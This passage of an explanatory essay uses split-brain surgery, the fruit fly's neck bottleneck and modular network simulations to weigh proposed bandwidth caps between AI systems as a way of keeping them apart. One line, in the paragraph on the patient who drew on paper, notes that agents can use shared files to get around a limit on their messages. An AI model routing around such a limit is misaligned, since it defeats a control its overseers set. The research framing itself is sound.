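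Bekir and colleagues, from the same team, compared BT's performance on behavioural tests with that of three patients who had complete sections. They expected his hemispheres to share visual information but not information from touch. The table gives the number of correct answers for three of the tests. In each pair of rows, the first task needs only one hemisphere and the second needs both.

| Task | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
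|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers appear on the right | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| Say how many fingers appear on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | not tested |
| Locate a touch, using the same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Locate a touch, using the other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Name an object in the right hand | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
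| Name an object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

BT did about equally well whether or not a task required communication between his hemispheres. The touch test is the most convincing, because BT was right every time and the others did no better than guessing. The naming test is weaker evidence, since BT named only one more left-hand object than NR did. TJ had only one naming trial because she insisted she felt nothing in her left hand, although she could locate touches on it accurately when she answered with the same hand.

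### Why other partial cuts did more damage

Earlier patients with similar operations did worse than BT. Gazzaniga describes J.Kn., whose doctors believed his callosum was completely cut until a scan showed an intact splenium. He could pass visual but not tactile information between his hemispheres. Funnell and colleagues report the same pattern in patients who kept only a third of the splenium.

One possible reason is the time between surgery and testing. Bekir and colleagues note that researchers tested some of the earlier patients within six months of surgery, and J.Kn. probably within a year. BT's first tests came almost six years after his surgery. By then, his brain may have learned to send all kinds of information through fibres that originally served vision. Miller, one of the researchers, told Fernandez that the scans showed some "unusual routing" from the front of the brain to the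 back. But nobody tested BT soon after his operation, so he may never have had a disconnection syndrome.

Time can't be the whole explanation. Another patient, V.P., kept some fibres at both ends of the callosum. Funnell and colleagues found that more than five years after surgery, she still couldn't compare the colours, sizes or shapes of objects on opposite sides. But when they showed her two words, such as "break" and "fast", she always drew the combined meaning, breakfast. Her remaining fibres seemed to carry some information about what words meant but almost none about how things looked.

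The number of remaining fibres may matter as well. Bekir and colleagues suggest that a brain needs a minimum number of fibres to reorganise, and that J.Kn. may have had too few. In the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), a set of conference abstracts, the neuroscientist Christof Koch argues on theoretical grounds that at some point in the operation, cutting a few more fibres would split one conscious mind into two. His prediction is about consciousness rather than performance, and nobody has located a threshold for either.

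### People born without a callosum

Some people never develop a corpus callosum but often have no disconnection syndrome. *Intact Bilateral Resting-State Networks in the Absence of the Corpus Callosum* compared eight such adults of normal intelligence with eight matched controls and found that the brain networks of those without a corpus callosum still spanned both hemispheres. Researchers have also found unusual nerve tracts in people with this condition that connect regions on the two sides through the midbrain and the underside of the forebrain. These tracts could explain how information about touch gets across.

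A brain that grows up without its main link can therefore build others. Adults who lose the link are less able to do so, but early damage may make a difference. Gazzaniga describes P.S., who showed signs of a brain abnormality at age two and had a complete callosotomy at 15. He later became able to pass the name of almost anything he saw from one hemisphere to the other. He apparently passed the sound of the word, because when one hemisphere saw "rows", the other was just as likely to understand "rose". This short code didn't let him compare faces or meaningless shapes.

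### What the tests could miss

BT is one person, and epilepsy may have changed his brain long before the surgery. The tests were short and simple, and Bekir and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed problems caused by losing the front of the callosum. The tests could also have missed a loss of speed or fine detail. The deeper routes probably don't explain BT's results, since the patients with complete sections had them too and still failed.

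The scans have a different weakness, because two regions can be active together without communicating. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026), in *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, scanned eight patients, six of them with complete sections, while they watched a film. Activity in the separated hemispheres became more synchronised, presumably because both received the same pictures and sounds. BT's scans are persuasive mainly because his behaviour matches them.

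Patients can also pass information between their hemispheres outside the brain. Funnell and colleagues describe a man with a completely severed corpus callosum who saw "tooth" on one side and "brush" on the other, and often drew a toothbrush. He did this far less when he couldn't see the paper. Both hemispheres could control the drawing hand, so each could apparently add to what was already on the page. He never drew the combination for pairs like "break" and "fast", where neither word alone suggests the answer. The paper served as a shared memory, much as agents can use files to get around a limit on their messages.

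Such tricks complicate a long-running dispute about how divided these patients are. Edward de Haan reports in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's abstracts that two patients with complete cuts could identify things anywhere in view and respond with either hand or in words, but couldn't compare items on opposite sides. Miller's team gave some of its own patients a similar test while tracking their eyes, and found no sign that one system controlled both hemispheres. Researchers on both sides of the dispute agree that detailed visual comparison fails, so the evidence that a complete cut causes specific losses holds whoever is right about the rest.

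### How thin a centimetre is

The tenth of the callosum that BT kept was still a large link, with about 25 million fibres if they are evenly packed. The proposed cap of 1 MB per second would slow data-centre links by a factor of 50,000 or more. Reducing the callosum by a factor of 50,000 would leave about 5,000 fibres.

BT's case therefore shows that a brain can lose nine-tenths of a very wide channel without obvious harm if it has years to adjust. That resembles the training experiments in which replicas sent a small fraction of their updates, and it fits the diminishing returns that rate-distortion theory predicts for each extra bit. We can't infer from it what would happen with a channel thousands of times narrower. The number of fibres is only a rough guide to bandwidth, because nobody measured how many bits they carried before or after the operation.

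### A fly's neck

A fruit fly's brain controls its body through fewer than 5,000 fibres. These run through the neck to a nerve cord that does much the same job as a human spinal cord. In *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) mapped the neurons and connections in the brain and cord of one adult female, a project first released in 2025. They sliced the fly into 7,010 thin sections, photographed each one with an electron microscope and traced the neurons with software. People then spent the equivalent of 38.6 years of full-time work correcting the tracing.

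A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons and its nerve cord about 20,000. Around 1,300 neurons run down from the brain to the cord and 1,800 run up, not counting sensory neurons that go straight to the brain. Fewer than 1% of the brain's neurons therefore send signals down the neck, which *Comparative connectomics of Drosophila descending and ascending neurons* describes as both a physical and an information bottleneck. Yet the fly can walk, fly, groom itself and escape from predators.

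It manages this because the cord works out most of the details. Bates and colleagues estimated how strongly each neuron could influence every other, using a model in which a signal spreads through the network in proportion to the number of connections. For most groups of neurons that drive muscles or organs, the strongest influence came from sensors in the same part of the body. A leg's sensors and muscles, for example, form a loop that can correct a movement without waiting for the brain. *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output*, which maps the cord of a male fly, found that neurons from the brain mostly act on the neurons that drive muscles through circuits in the cord, and seldom connect to them directly. These circuits turn a simple command into a coordinated movement.

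When a fly is about to land, for example, the looming surface causes a neuron called DNp10 to send a signal down the neck. Its connections suggest that it switches on the muscles that extend the legs and switches off those that bend them. When a foot touches the surface, sensors in the leg activate a second neuron, which blocks DNp10 and stops the extension. The brain only has to send the cord a signal to start, not a picture of the surface or a plan for each joint, because the cord and the leg control the rest of the movement.

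Like low-communication training, this depends on dividing the work so that most of the necessary information stays on one side of the link. Evolution has had a very long time to produce such a division in the fly, so the fly's success doesn't show that people could find one for any task they choose.

The map shows which neurons connect, but not what signals they send, and Bates and colleagues stress that their influence scores are no substitute for experiments. They had identified the neurons on both sides of only 18% of the connections. Because every fly has roughly the same neck, the map also can't show how behaviour would change if the neck had half or twice as many neurons.

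### Modules that share one bit

Simulations can vary the width of a link in a way that surgery and anatomy can't. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built small neural networks from two modules of 25 artificial neurons each. Each module received an image of a different handwritten digit. The network had to output the first digit if both were odd or both were even, and the second digit otherwise. With a 0 and a 3, the answer was 3.

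The modules could solve this if each recognised its own digit and sent the other a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even. Béna and Goodman varied the number of connections between the modules from one in each direction to all 625, and trained the networks at each setting. They measured specialisation, meaning how far each module dealt with its own digit and not the other's. For one of their three measures, they trained a separate small network to read each digit from a module's activity. For another, they switched a module off and recorded how much performance fell.

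The modules specialised strongly only when they had very few connections. With one connection in nine, a level that network scientists would call highly modular, specialisation was still weak. An earlier version, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), used modules of 100 neurons. On two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections remained.

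A narrow link wasn't enough to make the modules specialise either. When the two digits were usually the same, the modules didn't specialise, because each could learn about both digits from its own picture. When both modules saw both pictures, module size mattered more than the link, and the modules specialised mainly when each was too small to recognise two digits. If the modules had many connections, specialisation also fell within a single run, as soon as they began to communicate.

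These results suggest that designers who want to keep an AI system's abilities in separate parts may need an extremely narrow link between them, because parts that train together may otherwise each learn some of the other's job. The networks were tiny, however, and the results may not apply to teams of language-model agents, which usually have most of the relevant skills before anyone connects them.

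The simulations also come closest to a dose-response curve for how performance changes as a link gets wider. Santander and colleagues' first group of patients provides only three points, with about 62%, 10% and none of the callosum left, each based on one or a few people with different medical histories. In the simulations, accuracy was above chance at every width and rose as Béna and Goodman added connections, even though one bit would have been enough in principle. But each new connection also added a weight to train, so the improvement may have come from the extra weights rather than the extra communication. A single connection could also carry more than one bit, because it passed a number with many possible values at each of several time steps. To measure the effect of bandwidth alone, researchers would have to keep the modules and their weights the same and vary only how many bits can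 pass between them.
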